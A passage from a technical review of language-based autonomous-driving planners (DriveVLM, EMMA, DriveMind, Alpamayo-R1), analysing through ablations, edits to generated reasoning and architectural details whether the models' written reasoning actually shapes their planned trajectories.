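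The link between text and driving is weaker still because the two branches run asynchronously, and Tian and colleagues write that the planner "can selectively receive" the slow trajectory. When it doesn't, DriveVLM's text is commentary separate from the driving, like LINGO-1's. If a child runs into the road half a second after DriveVLM has generated "go straight at a constant speed", the fast planner should brake at once, even though the latest text still describes a car keeping its speed. An investigator who later reads that text will learn little about why the car braked unless the log also shows which slow trajectory, if any, the planner had received.

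In DriveVLM-Dual, the text and the path may also have a common cause. The system projects boxes from a 3D object detector onto the image and matches them to the critical objects that DriveVLM has named. For each match, it adds the object's position, orientation and past movement to the language model's prompt. If the planner receives the same detections through $f$, a detected bicycle can change both the text and the path.

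An experiment that edits the reasoning in such a system should therefore measure both trajectories. If replacing "change lane to the left" with "stop" moved the end of the slow trajectory by 20 m and the end of the fast one by 2 m, the refinement would have removed 90% of the edit's effect on the endpoint.

### EMMA writes its coordinates as ordinary text

Waymo's EMMA has no second planner. Waymo (2024) introduced it as a research model built on Google's Gemini, and Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) mainly used Gemini 1.0 Nano-1 in *EMMA*. The model takes camera images and a text prompt as input and produces all its output as text, including the trajectory.

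In one of their examples, the model receives a prompt with the instruction "go straight" and the car's past positions, velocities and accelerations, and predicts the car's path over the next five seconds. Its answer is 25 waypoints, beginning "0.83, 0.01 and 1.72, 0.01", where each pair gives the distance ahead and the sideways offset in metres. The latest speed in the prompt is 3.98 m/s, which alone would put the car about 0.80 m ahead after a fifth of a second, the time of the first waypoint. The car's past motion therefore nearly determines the first waypoint, but it constrains the last one, 31.83 m ahead, much less.

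Hwang and colleagues represented positions with ordinary digits so that planning could reuse as much as possible of what Gemini had learned from text, although special tokens would have made the answers shorter. EMMA therefore has no action expert between the language and the trajectory. After writing "Brake", the network computes the next digit the same way it would compute the next word.

When EMMA uses chain-of-thought reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before an answer), it generates four pieces of text before the waypoints. Hwang and colleagues produced the training text for all four automatically.

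| Part, in order | Example | Source of the training text |
|---|---|---|
| Scene description | clear weather, daytime, a four-lane street | Gemini models |
| Critical objects | "pedestrian at [9.01, 3.22]" | Separate perception and prediction models |
| Behaviour of those objects | the pedestrian may be preparing to cross | Gemini models |
| Meta-decision | "Brake, then keep low speed." | A rule applied to the car's recorded future path |

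The rule for the meta-decision looks at the car's speed now, after one second and after three seconds. If a moving car slows down in both intervals, the label is "Brake." There are 12 such categories. Call the category $m$. Since the rule calculates $m$ from the recorded trajectory $a$, no uncertainty about $m$ remains once $a$ is known, and

$$I(a; m \mid x) = H(m \mid x) - H(m \mid a, x) = H(m \mid x)$$

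This is the largest value the mutual information can take. During training, the label removes all uncertainty about which category the driver's path falls into, up to $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits. When the scene allows more than one manoeuvre, imitation strongly trains EMMA to produce waypoints that follow the meta-decision.

The incentive is weaker for the stated cause. The method first labels the change of speed, then adds a cause, such as a traffic sign or a critical object, if it can identify one. "Brake for the pedestrian" means the recorded car slowed down and the labelling tool attributed this to the pedestrian. EMMA's waypoints may depend on "brake" but not on "for the pedestrian".

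Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that EMMA's driving decision is not guaranteed to agree with its other outputs. They often observed agreement but give no rate. EMMA can also detect objects in 3D, but it does so in response to a separate prompt, so the resulting list of objects is not part of its planning input. In one demonstration, EMMA's planned path slows for a squirrel, which they had not explicitly trained it to detect.

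### How much planning improved with reasoning

Hwang and colleagues used an internal Waymo dataset to measure the effect of each part of the reasoning text. They took one frame from each of the dataset's 24 million driving scenarios. The model received two seconds of history and predicted the next five seconds of driving. The baseline was the same kind of model without any reasoning text.

| Text before the waypoints | Relative improvement in planning |
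|---|---|
| Scene description | 0.0% |
| Critical objects | 1.5% |
| Meta-decision | 3.0% |
| Critical objects and meta-decision | 5.7% |
| Critical objects, their behaviour and meta-decision | 6.7% |

The best result, 6.7%, comes from a model that does not write the scene description, although the caption attributes it to a combination of all elements. The meta-decision, the part closest to an action, helps most. Combining it with the critical objects gives a 5.7% gain, more than the 4.5% sum of their separate gains. Perhaps a decision to brake is more useful to the model when it also has the location of the object to brake for.

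The ablation has no error bars, so these differences may be partly noise. In another experiment, Hwang and colleagues trained EMMA on several driving tasks together and reported standard deviations of 2.8 to 2.9 percentage points for the change in planning performance. If the reasoning ablation were equally noisy, the gains of 1.5% and 3.0% would be hard to distinguish from zero, though the full 6.7% gain would be more convincing.

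Another set of results uses settings that match the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of driving scenarios. Reasoning reduced EMMA's error at five seconds from 0.681 to 0.664 m, or 2.5%. EMMA+, which had first trained on Waymo's much larger internal dataset, improved from 0.610 to 0.543 m, or 11%. (The 13.5% that Hwang and colleagues highlight compares EMMA+ with an earlier planner called Wayformer, so only part of it is due to reasoning.)

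An average gain of 6.7 cm doesn't show how much reasoning helps in any particular manoeuvre. The model might place the car a few centimetres better in every scene, or it might correct a 20 m error in one scene out of 300 and change nothing elsewhere. Only the second would help much with the rare situations that developers have in mind.

For this benchmark, EMMA also generates up to 24 candidate trajectories and selects the one with the smallest average distance to the others. If every candidate has its own reasoning, this selection resembles a vote. If 14 candidates brake and 10 keep their speed, for example, the selected one will probably brake. Editing the reasoning for one candidate might then leave the result unchanged, even if every candidate followed its own reasoning exactly. An experimenter testing the effect of such edits would have to edit the reasoning for every candidate or turn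 off the selection.

### Other explanations of the gain

Extra supervision during training can improve planning without any help from the text at the moment of driving, as OmniDrive's questions and answers seem to have done. EMMA learns by predicting the reasoning tokens $r_i$ and the trajectory tokens $a_j$, and the training loss adds up the penalties for both:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(r_i \mid r_{<i}, x) \; - \sum_j \log p_\theta(a_j \mid a_{<j}, r, x)$$

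The first sum contains no waypoints, but training on it changes the same weights $\theta$. To predict "pedestrian at [9.01, 3.22]", the network has to learn to locate pedestrians in the images. The trained model can then use the pedestrian's location from its internal state for planning, whether or not it has written the location down. Tang and colleagues suggest in their survey that written reasoning may be most useful as this kind of scaffold for training a model that later acts with shorter text or none.

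A result from Hwang and colleagues supports this explanation. They found no significant difference in quality between models that predict the reasoning first and models that predict the trajectory first, once training had converged. They conclude that EMMA could write its trajectory first and stop there when time is short. If a model that writes its trajectory first plans equally well, then the gain also does not require the model to use its written reasoning when it plans.

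However, this does not show that the version that reasons first does not use its text. That version may have learned to follow its meta-decision, like Model B in the first section, while the version that plans first works directly from the images, like Model A, and the two could still have the same average error. The way Waymo made the meta-decision labels makes this fairly likely. Hwang and colleagues also report the finding without figures, so the size of any remaining difference is unknown.

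Reasoning might also help because it gives the network more computation. A language model runs its layers again for every token it writes, so writing a paragraph before the first waypoint gives it dozens of extra passes over the scene. These could improve the waypoints even if the words were meaningless. EMMA's results count against this explanation. A model that writes the trajectory before its reasoning does no worse than one that reasons first, although it gets no extra passes before the waypoints. Writing the scene description first does add passes, but it improved planning by 0.0%. A more direct test would replace the reasoning with the same number of filler tokens, both in training and while driving, but neither team reports one.

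Finally, the benefit might come from selecting the relevant object. Planning is easier once a model has picked out the one pedestrian who matters from the dozens of objects on a street. DriveVLM's ablation fits this explanation. Adding the analysis of critical objects reduced the average error on nuScenes from 0.49 to 0.44 m, although the collision rate barely changed, from 0.36% to 0.35%. But the waypoints might depend causally on the written words "bicycle ahead", or training on such words might have taught the network to give bicycles more weight internally, which would not be causal dependence on the text.

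It is hard to tell whether EMMA plans better because it writes down critical objects before the waypoints or because it has learned to detect objects. Writing them down improved planning by 1.5%. When Hwang and colleagues added object detection and lane estimation as separate training tasks, planning improved by 1.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, even though the detected objects were never part of the planning text. With so much noise, the similarity may be a coincidence. An experimenter could learn more by making the model name the wrong object, such as a parked car across the street, and checking whether its planned path gets worse.

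The DriveVLM ablation has two further limits. First, its baseline still writes the hierarchical plan, so the comparison does not test the meta-actions, which were the most useful part of EMMA's reasoning. Second, the largest reduction in collisions, from 0.35% to 0.27%, came when Tian and colleagues added 3D detections to the prompt. These are new input rather than reasoning, and DriveVLM's headline score of 0.40 m was obtained with them.

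The published ablations therefore make extra computation an unlikely explanation for EMMA's gain. The gain could still come from extra supervision, from object selection or, in the version that reasons first, from the text's influence on the plan. The same explanations could apply to the gain that NVIDIA reports for Alpamayo-R1 over a trajectory-only baseline. Separating them requires controlled training with and without reasoning, as in the DriveMind experiments, and editing the reasoning text that a trained model generates.

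### The 2024 scores and later work

A low error on nuScenes is weak evidence of reasoning of any kind. EMMA's best-known results on this benchmark come from models that wrote no reasoning. EMMA's average error was 0.32 m and EMMA+'s was 0.29 m, compared with 0.40 m for DriveVLM. Ego-MLP, a small network that plans from the car's own motion, reached 0.35 m. EMMA's architecture reached 0.37 m with randomly initialised weights instead of Gemini's learned ones. Hwang and colleagues themselves point out that extrapolating the car's past path is enough to solve many nuScenes scenes.

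The scores are also out of date. Tang and colleagues list two later systems, FSDrive at 0.28 m and AutoDrive-R² at 0.19 m, though they warn against ranking results obtained under different protocols. FSDrive predicts the future scene as its intermediate step rather than writing a description.

The conference version of *DriveVLM* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Li Auto and Tsinghua deployed DriveVLM-Dual on a production vehicle and found it effective in real driving. The deployment is evidence that the dual design can run in a car, but it does not show how often the planner accepted the slow trajectory, which a passenger would need to know before relying on the text.

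At Waymo, Hwang continued to present the link between description and driving as a research problem. AI Engineer (2025), in its notes on his talk at that year's World's Fair, describes demonstrations in which Gemini recognised a flock of birds taking off and a scooter rider slipping on a wet road at night. AI Engineer then asks how such understanding can become an input to driving rather than just a description of what happened.

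The journal version of *EMMA* describes a faster configuration that runs at three frames per second, compared with 1.8 for the earlier planner UniAD. Hwang and colleagues achieved this speed partly by shortening the action sequences and partly by removing the explicit reasoning. They don't report planning error for this configuration, so it is unclear how much of the 6.7% gain a model keeps when it stops generating the reasoning.

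## DriveMind: training the same planner with and without reasoning

In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song, Huai and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison than the EMMA and DriveVLM ablations. They trained a planner repeatedly on the same recorded drives, leaving out the reasoning, the images or the data about the car's own motion. The planner did equally well without reasoning. It also did equally well without images, which makes the first result hard to interpret, because a planner that doesn't need images gains little from reasoning about them.

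### How GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning

The training corpus, DriveMind, contains about 50,000 samples covering 61 types of scenario. They come from nuPlan, a public collection of recorded drives with standard tests for planners. In each sample, the model receives eight current camera views and a text prompt with the car's velocity, its positions and velocities over the past three seconds, and the centre of the next stretch of road on its route. Song and colleagues call these text inputs "priors". The model writes about the lanes, traffic lights, signs, weather and nearby road users, then states a driving decision. Finally, it lists the car's position and velocity every 0.2 seconds for the next three seconds.

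GPT-4.1 wrote the analyses for the training data from nuPlan's annotations, which recorded each object's position and the state of the traffic lights. To write the decision, it also received the path the expert driver later took. It was instructed to sound predictive, avoid mentioning the known future, and include the expected changes in position and velocity. The decision therefore contains information about the trajectory, as EMMA's meta-decision does.

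In one sample, the car was moving at 3.72 m/s, above the 3.24 m/s limit, in what looks like a hotel drop-off area. The driver slowed to 3.21 m/s over the next three seconds, and GPT-4.1 explained this as adjusting to the posted limit while following a gentle left curve. That is plausible, but the driver may have slowed only for the curve. Human reviewers checked 5,000 samples for accurate descriptions, sound logic and consistency with the expert's path, and found two that needed rewriting, but these checks could not establish why the driver slowed.

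### What happened when parts of the input were missing

Song and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, with supervised fine-tuning and tested them on 14 types of scenarios, using up to 200 of each type. The open-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on whether the planned path stays within set distances and angles of the expert's path.

| Writes reasoning first | Images | Text inputs about the car | Open-loop score at 3 s | ADE at 3 s |
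|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Past motion, current state, route | 92.56 | 0.33 m |
| No | Yes | Past motion, current state, route | 92.58 | 0.33 m |
| No | No | Past motion, current state, route | 92.92 | 0.32 m |
| Yes | Yes | Current state, route | 82.82 | 0.78 m |
| Yes | Yes | Route | 57.70 | 2.04 m |
| Yes | Yes | None | 54.56 | 2.26 m |

Removing the reasoning changed the score by 0.02 points. The planner without reasoning had more collisions, 2.55% against 2.15%, but on at most 2,800 scenarios that gap is about one standard error. The pattern was the same for a second model, LLaVA-1.6, whose full version scored 92.22 and whose version without reasoning or images scored 93.03.

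An average can hide gains in some scenes and losses in others. *LaST-VLA* (2026) notes that two earlier projects, AdaThinkDrive and AutoVLA, found that written reasoning made planning worse in some scenarios. Song and colleagues broke down their results by scenario type, but they compared the full model with one that had neither reasoning nor images, so the breakdown does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The model without either scored higher in 12 of the 14 types, including lane changes and turns. The full model's largest advantage was 0.21 points, in stationary traffic.

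They also retrained OmniDrive on DriveMind with the reasoning split into separate tasks, such as detection and planning, so the model did not write reasoning that led to its plan. It scored 92.96, at most a few tenths of a point above the planner trained on trajectories alone, so the extra supervision that may have helped EMMA did little for OmniDrive.

The large fall in scores came when the text inputs were missing, partly because the model then had no direct information about the car's speed. Song and colleagues interpret the fall as proof that the planners rely on a shortcut. But the images show only a single moment, and a car at 5 m/s can produce the same picture as one at 10 m/s, even though the faster car will travel 15 m further in three seconds at constant speed. Even a planner that reasoned perfectly about the scene would have to guess the speed. The scores fit this explanation,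 as removing the past motion lowered them by 9.7 points, removing the current state lowered them by another 25.1, and removing the route lowered them by only 3.1.

Song and colleagues do not list a version of the planner trained with neither reasoning nor text inputs. It would provide the most useful comparison for the model with reasoning and no text inputs, which scored 54.56, because reasoning has the best chance of helping when the planner must rely on its cameras. The nearest substitute is OmniDrive without text inputs, which scored 57.32, but the two models differ in more than reasoning.

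### The same shortcut in planners that produce no text

Planners that produce no language can take this shortcut too. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones. VAD's object detection failed completely, but its average error on nuScenes rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. Halving the speed given to VAD raised the error to 3.19 m. A rule that kept the car going straight at its current speed had an error of 0.83 m, lower than the 1.03 m of the planner UniAD without data on the car's motion.

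Li and colleagues blame the dataset and the metrics. In nuScenes, 73.9% of the data is straight driving, and displacement error barely penalises a path that leaves the road by half a metre. Blank images did increase the rate at which VAD's planned paths crossed the kerb, from 2.47% to 3.71%. In another planner, a map-perception task reduced the collision rate in turns from 2.25% to 0.78%, although the average displacement error over all scenes got worse.

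These explanations only partly fit DriveMind. Its test scenarios include many turns and lane changes, and Song and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in which a car that leaves the drivable area scores zero. The blind planner scored 92.54 on that test, and the full model scored 92.38. However, the test extends no more than three seconds ahead, other road users replay their recorded movements, and the score has no component for running a red light.

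The text inputs also contain more information about the scene than they seem to. In the drop-off sample, the car's sideways velocity over the previous three seconds was −1.27, −0.85, −0.45 and −0.10 m/s, with positive values to the left. Extending that trend at its average rate gives 0.29, 0.68 and 1.07 m/s for the next three seconds, compared with the expert's 0.28, 0.63 and 0.87. The route point, 29.6 m ahead and 10.6 m to the left, also indicates the road's direction. A planner can therefore follow the curve using only the text inputs.

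The past motion also records how a human driver responded to the scene. In scenarios where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, the blind planner scored 90.81 and the full model 90.14. The human driver had seen the pedestrian and slowed down or stopped, so a planner that continues the recorded motion appears to yield. Relatedly, Li and colleagues question using past trajectories as input because a human produced them, not the model under test.

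In the notation of the first section, $I(a; r \mid x) \le H(a \mid x)$, so the text cannot add more information about the action than the other inputs leave uncertain. The bound holds here because the model writes its coordinates as digits, and the entropy of a discrete quantity cannot be negative. If three seconds of past motion predict the path to within about 0.3 m, $H(a \mid x)$ is small, and the decision text can add little even though GPT-4.1 could see the answer when writing it. DriveMind also has few scenes where the text could settle a real choice, since only 131 of its roughly 50,000 training samples carry a lane-change label.

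### Putting a contradictory decision in the text

Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models tests whether learning to write reasoning improves planning, not whether a particular model uses the reasoning it writes. They are right about the ablations. Like EMMA's equal results with either output order, the ablations don't show whether a model uses its reasoning.

They also write that Song and colleagues did not edit the reasoning of a fixed model, which is true of the original version but not the revised one. In the revision, Song and colleagues replaced the driving decision with a contradictory one and let the model produce its trajectory from there. The open-loop score was 92.39, almost the same as the 92.56 for the model trained with reasoning and left to write its own text. This is the study's most direct evidence that the decision text has little influence on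 the plan.

However, the score is a crude measure for this purpose because it compares the edited plan with the expert's path rather than with the model's own plan before the edit. A three-second plan counts as a miss only if some point is more than 6 m from the expert's path, and a scenario gets no points only if more than 30% of its plans are misses. A car at 4 m/s that brakes evenly to a stop over three seconds ends up 6 m short of where it would have been at constant speed, which is not a miss. A sideways move of one lane is not a miss either. An edited model could therefore follow "stop" at low speed, or "move left" at any speed, without losing points.

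At 10 m/s, the same braking would leave the car 15 m short, so the score would have dropped if the planner had often followed the edited decision at that speed. The result therefore shows that the planner does not reliably follow its decision, but its plans could still shift by a metre or two. Measuring the distance between the plans before and after the edit, as Manalu and colleagues do for released models, would detect those smaller shifts.

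The edit also changed only the decision. The rest of the reasoning still described the original lanes, lights and vehicles, and the plan may have depended on those passages.

### Attention weights and altered motion data

Song and colleagues also measured the attention of a version with additional RL training while it was generating the trajectory. In the final layer, 27.0% of attention went to the text inputs about the car and its route, 19.4% to the generated reasoning and 1.8% to the images. They conclude that reasoning and planning are "almost entirely disconnected".

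A share of 19.4% does not support that. The reasoning received more attention than the motion and route data in both the shallow layers (17.1% against 11.5%) and the middle layers (21.1% against 17.9%). But these figures are not good evidence for a connection either. The measure adds up attention over all the tokens in a passage, so longer passages tend to score higher, and the reasoning is much longer than the motion data. A token can also receive attention without changing the output, as Kim and colleagues noted about their attention maps. Song and colleagues themselves describe high attention to the reasoning as a sign of correlation.

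Two probes change the input directly. The first adds a false sideways velocity equal to 10% of the car's speed. At 10 m/s, that would carry a car 3 m to the side in three seconds, but the plan's endpoint moved about 8.7 m in the RL-trained model and 7.6 m in OmniDrive. In one straight-driving scene, the RL-trained model's plan swerved even though its written reasoning still called for only minor steering.

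Song and colleagues assume that a planner reasoning from the images would ignore or correct the false velocity. This is doubtful, because still images show the car's position and heading but not how fast it is sliding sideways. Swerving that far is a fault either way, and since the reasoning text stayed the same when the trajectory changed, the reasoning alone does not determine the trajectory.

The second probe, which is more informative, mirrors the sideways part of the car's past path, so that a car that came from the left appears to have come from the right. The current state and the images stay the same. Both models consistently reversed the direction of their plans. The RL-trained model often still generated reasoning for a left turn, which matched the images, but then planned a right turn. Past motion and the text usually agree in ordinary driving, but when they disagreed here, the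 trajectory followed the past motion.

Both probes change $x$ and let the model write its own $r$. They show that these planners fail Foutter and colleagues' strict definition of faithfulness, but not that the text has no influence, since a planner that relied mostly on past motion and a little on the text would behave the same way. A car that has been standing at a junction would be a better test, because its past motion doesn't favour either direction.

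### Rewarding the trajectory but not its agreement with the text

Song and colleagues applied GRPO to the model trained with reasoning, and its open-loop score fell slightly, from 92.56 to 92.25. This kind of RL post-training could make a model use its reasoning, because text that leads to better plans earns a higher reward. The training used 1,000 further samples and groups of eight outputs. The reward gave a weight of 0.45 to accurate positions, 0.45 to accurate velocities and 0.1 to the correct output format.

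The paper calls this a stress test of the disconnect and suggests that "forcibly aligning" reasoning with planning can be counterproductive. But the reward did not depend on whether the two agreed. A model that wrote "turn right" and correctly planned a left turn would have received the full reward. The experiment tests whether rewarding good trajectories alone makes the plans depend on the text. That was unlikely here, because the plans were already within 0.33 m of the expert's on average and better reasoning could hardly improve them. NVIDIA, by contrast, rewarded agreement between reasoning and actions when it trained Alpamayo-R1.

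In a later experiment, Song and colleagues added a reward for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and nearby road users that mattered in the scene. The models learned to mention more than 70% of them, but their plans still swerved when they were given a false velocity. This reward compares the text with the scene, so it doesn't train the planner to follow its own text either.

The result does help with a question that *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) raises about earlier work on the motion shortcut. When a planner ignores its camera images, it may have failed to extract the relevant facts or may have extracted them without using them. These models could describe most of the relevant objects, so for those objects the failure lies between the description and the plan.

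### The by-product hypothesis

From these results, Song and colleagues propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that the reasoning a model learns to write is a by-product of training and not a cause of the plan. This is probably close to true for the models they trained, because the contradictory decisions barely affected the score, and the plan followed the past motion when it disagreed with the text.

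The researchers also make a broader claim, that the disconnect is fundamental to current methods of training driving models. To rule out the possibility that it came from learning both outputs together, they trained a model first to write reasoning and then to plan from its own text. It scored 91.64 with the motion and route data and 49.61 without them. This shows the same reliance on those inputs, but again there is no matching planner without reasoning for comparison. Supporting the broader claim would also require tests on planners that use their images. A planner that can do without an image of a pedestrian can also do without a sentence about one, so finding that the sentence doesn't affect its plan reveals nothing specific about language.

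Li, Tian and colleagues separately report a similar reliance on past motion in *Drive-R1*, where vision-language models can achieve seemingly strong planning results from history data without understanding the images. The causal claim about reasoning is less settled. *VLADriveBench*, a closed-loop benchmark from June 2026, still describes it as unclear whether reasoning shapes the action or only correlates with it.

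*NoRD* (2026) cites the decoupling hypothesis as a motive for building a driving model that writes no reasoning. It also concedes that earlier models without reasoning had not yet proved competitive on benchmarks of rare and complex situations, where models that reason did best. In those situations, the car's past motion is a poorer guide to what it should do next, so a planner would gain most from using its text there.

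## Alpamayo-R1: how the written reasoning reaches the trajectory

The planners trained on DriveMind could plan three seconds ahead by continuing the car's past motion, without needing images or reasoning. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, the reasoning text is more likely to affect the trajectory, because the model plans more than six seconds ahead and many of its reasoning examples come from moments just before a driver changed what the car was doing. Like DriveVLM and EMMA, it is a reason-then-act model, but a separate network called the action expert produces the trajectory instead of the language model.

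Wang, Luo and colleagues published *Alpamayo-R1* in October 2025 and revised it in January 2026. The revised abstract reports planning up to 12% more accurate than a trajectory-only baseline on challenging cases, and 35% fewer close encounters with other road users in simulation. The first abstract reported 25% fewer close encounters and a 35% reduction in how often the car left the road. The revised abstract has no off-road figure. NVIDIA's research page for *Alpamayo-R1* carries the first abstract, with the older numbers.

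### From camera images to a trajectory

Suppose a car is approaching a stop sign while a black SUV crosses the junction. According to *Alpamayo 1* (2025), NVIDIA's model card for the version released under that later name, the model receives four recent frames from each of four cameras, and the car's position and orientation at 16 moments a tenth of a second apart. A vision encoder turns the images into tokens, which the model combines in one sequence with the motion history and any text, such as a navigation instruction.

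The language model, Cosmos-Reason, then writes a short passage such as "stop at the stop sign and yield to the black SUV". NVIDIA calls this a Chain of Causation because it links a driving decision to its causes. The action expert then generates 64 waypoints, a tenth of a second apart. The order of images, motion, reasoning and trajectory follows the factorisation $p(r \mid x)\,p(a \mid r, x)$ from the first section, with one network for each factor. In the released model, the language model has 8.2 billion parameters and the action expert has 2.3 billion.

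### Two forms of the same trajectory

Alpamayo-R1 does not predict positions directly. For each of the 64 steps it predicts an acceleration $u$ and a curvature $\kappa$, which measures how sharply the path bends. The car's speed $v$ and heading $\theta$ then follow from simple equations, with $\Delta T = 0.1$ s:

$$v' = v + \Delta T\,u, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \Delta T\,\kappa v + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta T^2 \kappa u$$

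A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² on a bend with a radius of 50 m ($\kappa = 0.02$ per metre) will slow to 9.8 m/s in a tenth of a second, while moving about 0.99 m and turning about 1.1°. The researchers chose to represent motion by acceleration and curvature because sensor noise in recorded positions often disturbed training.

To train the language model, Alpamayo-R1 rounds every acceleration and curvature to one of a fixed set of levels, each with its own token. Two values for each of 64 steps make 128 tokens. The model learns to predict these tokens after the reasoning, much as EMMA learns to predict its coordinates, so a single loss covers both words and actions.

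When the car is driving, the language model stops after the reasoning, and the action expert generates the trajectory. On the graphics card NVIDIA tested, this takes 8.75 ms, whereas generating the trajectory token by token would take 222 ms. Using the expert reduces the total time from 312 to 99 ms. Of those 99 ms, 70 are spent generating about 40 tokens of reasoning.

The expert uses flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a trajectory in small steps. In training, the researchers mix the recorded controls $a$ with noise $\epsilon$, and the expert learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded controls:

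$$a_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,\epsilon, \qquad \text{target} = a - \epsilon$$

For a single acceleration value, if the driver braked at −2 m/s² and the noise is 1, the halfway mixture is −0.5 and the target is −3. Moving the remaining half of the way adds half the target, −1.5, to the mixture and gives −2, the recorded value. On the road, the expert starts from pure noise and takes ten steps by default, or five in the timing test.

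At the start, the mixture is almost all noise and contains little information about the manoeuvre, so the expert has to infer the manoeuvre from the language model's output or the scene, and the reasoning could help most. The starting noise can also determine choices such as whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. A test of how edits to the reasoning affect the trajectory therefore has to reuse the same noise, because otherwise the trajectory may change even if the text has no effect.

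According to the training section, the model does not use the discrete trajectory tokens when driving, and the timings leave no room for generating them. One caption in the first version contradicts this by describing the expert as converting those tokens into waypoints. If the caption were correct, the expert would receive a finished plan and would have little need of the reasoning.

### How the expert reads the language model's state

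A language model of this kind computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at every layer. The key determines how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and the value is what they receive from it. The model stores both in the KV-cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token.

The expert has its own weights, but its attention has the same dimensions as the language model's, so it can compare its own queries with the stored keys. Leaving out a scaling constant and the expert's own tokens, a query $q$ retrieves

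$$\text{read}(q) = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j)}$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$. The sum runs over images, motion and reasoning together, and nothing in it reserves a share for the reasoning. If the weights on the reasoning tokens end up near zero, the expert drives like Model A in the first section. If they concentrate on the word "yield", it may drive like Model B.

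The reasoning is a small part of the cache. At 160 tokens per image, the paper's example figure, the released model's 16 images would take up 2,560 tokens, compared with about 40 for the reasoning text. The expert can still give a single word a large attention weight, but it has many other tokens to draw on when generating the trajectory.

The order of the sequence limits what a reasoning edit can change. The language model processes the images and the motion history before it generates any text, so their keys and values don't depend on the text. Replacing "yield" with "keep speed" changes only the keys and values from that word onwards. An expert that detects the black SUV from the keys and values of the images will still detect it after the edit. Foutter and colleagues' strict definition of a faithful policy rules out this kind of route from the scene to the action that bypasses the text.

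The entries for the reasoning also contain information from outside the text. The language model draws on the images when it computes the value for "yield", so that value may include the SUV's position or parts of a plan that isn't written down. Even if the expert attended mostly to the reasoning tokens, it might be using them as a summary of the scene rather than for their meaning.

### What the stop-gradient blocks

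A network learns by working out how a small change in each weight would change its loss (the gradient) and adjusting the weights accordingly. The expert's loss depends on the KV-cache, and the cache depends on the language model's weights, so ordinary training would adjust those weights too. NVIDIA prevents this by placing a stop-gradient on the cache. *FineART* (2026), which uses the same technique on two-armed robots, defines the operation:

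$$\text{sg}(x) = x, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{sg}(x)}{\partial x} = 0$$

When the model runs, the stored numbers reach the expert unaltered, so the written reasoning can influence the trajectory. During training, the expert's loss treats these numbers as constants. The expert can therefore learn to use the reasoning better, but its errors cannot change how the language model writes it.

The design comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found that gradients from a new expert with random initial weights can damage a language model's ability to follow instructions. In one demonstration, a robot told to clear away a spoon picked up a piece of rubbish instead. Freezing the language model also failed, because it had never learned what a robot needs in order to move. Driess and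 colleagues therefore trained the language model on discrete action tokens and let the expert learn from the model's cached state without sending gradients back to the model.

NVIDIA's language model also learns from actions in this way. Training it to predict the 128 action tokens changes how it represents every word before them, so the cache entry for "yield" may already be a useful signal for braking when the expert reads it. The stop-gradient keeps the expert's training signal from reaching the language model, but doesn't block the signal from predicting these tokens.

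Alpamayo-R1 has two trajectories, which may depend on the text differently. The language model predicts one as tokens, and the expert generates the one the car follows. After writing "yield", the language model might predict tokens for braking, while the expert, using the same cache, relies on the images and generates a trajectory that keeps the car moving. A test showing that an edit to the text changes the token trajectory therefore wouldn't prove that the edit changes the car's path.

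### How annotators decide what the reason was

The first version of *Alpamayo-R1* criticizes earlier driving datasets for giving vague advice ("be cautious"), naming irrelevant causes such as sunny weather, and citing events that had not happened yet. Its own labels begin with a keyframe. If a driver braked for a pedestrian, the keyframe is half a second before the braking began.

Annotators start with the two seconds before the keyframe and note what could have influenced the driver, such as a red light, a stopped car or the usable width of the lane. Then they watch the next six seconds and pick out what the driver did first. They choose from a closed list of seven decisions about speed, such as "yield" or "stop for static constraints", and eight about steering, such as "lane change" or "in-lane nudge", with at most one of each kind. Finally, they write a sentence that connects the decision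 to causes they had already noted. If there are several possible causes, they should prefer the immediate one. For example, a car further back in the queue at a red light stops because of the car in front of it rather than the light.

People do this for about a tenth of the data. For the rest, models such as GPT-5 follow a similar procedure, using the recorded path and a list of meta-actions as well as the future video. The dataset contains 700,000 video segments.

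The split at the keyframe prevents teachers from attributing the braking to a pedestrian who steps out three seconds later, an error they tend to make when they have access to the future. The decision itself, however, comes by design from what happens after the keyframe.

### Why the expert has a reason to read the decision

NVIDIA's annotators see the future path when they choose the decision, so the training text carries information about the action that the images do not, as DriveVLM's and EMMA's labels did. This suggests that the action expert can learn to predict the trajectory better by using the text, although NVIDIA does not draw that conclusion.

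NVIDIA's list of scenarios includes drivers who yield to pedestrians and drivers who keep going because they have right of way or because the pedestrian lets them pass. When a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb, the images up to the keyframe may look alike in both cases, but the labels differ. If half the drivers brake at 2 m/s² and the other half hold their speed, the best single guess from the images alone is −1 m/s², with a mean squared error of 1. With the label, the error can fall to zero. The real expert also sees the noisy mixture, which partly reveals the answer, but using the label can still reduce its error.

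The keyframe also falls half a second before the driver brakes, when the past motion still looks like steady driving. An expert that only continued this motion, as the DriveMind planners did, would get the manoeuvre wrong.

The incentive is strongest for the decision. The stated causes were all visible before the keyframe, so in principle the images already contain them. But annotators keep only the causes that led to the driver's decision, so the selection also depends on what happens after the keyframe. If the text includes construction cones on the left, a nudge to the right becomes more likely. The expert could learn to use the word "cones" as a hint about steering instead of reacting to the cones themselves.

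None of this establishes what the expert learned, and where the images already settle the manoeuvre, the label adds almost nothing.

### Planning with and without the reasoning

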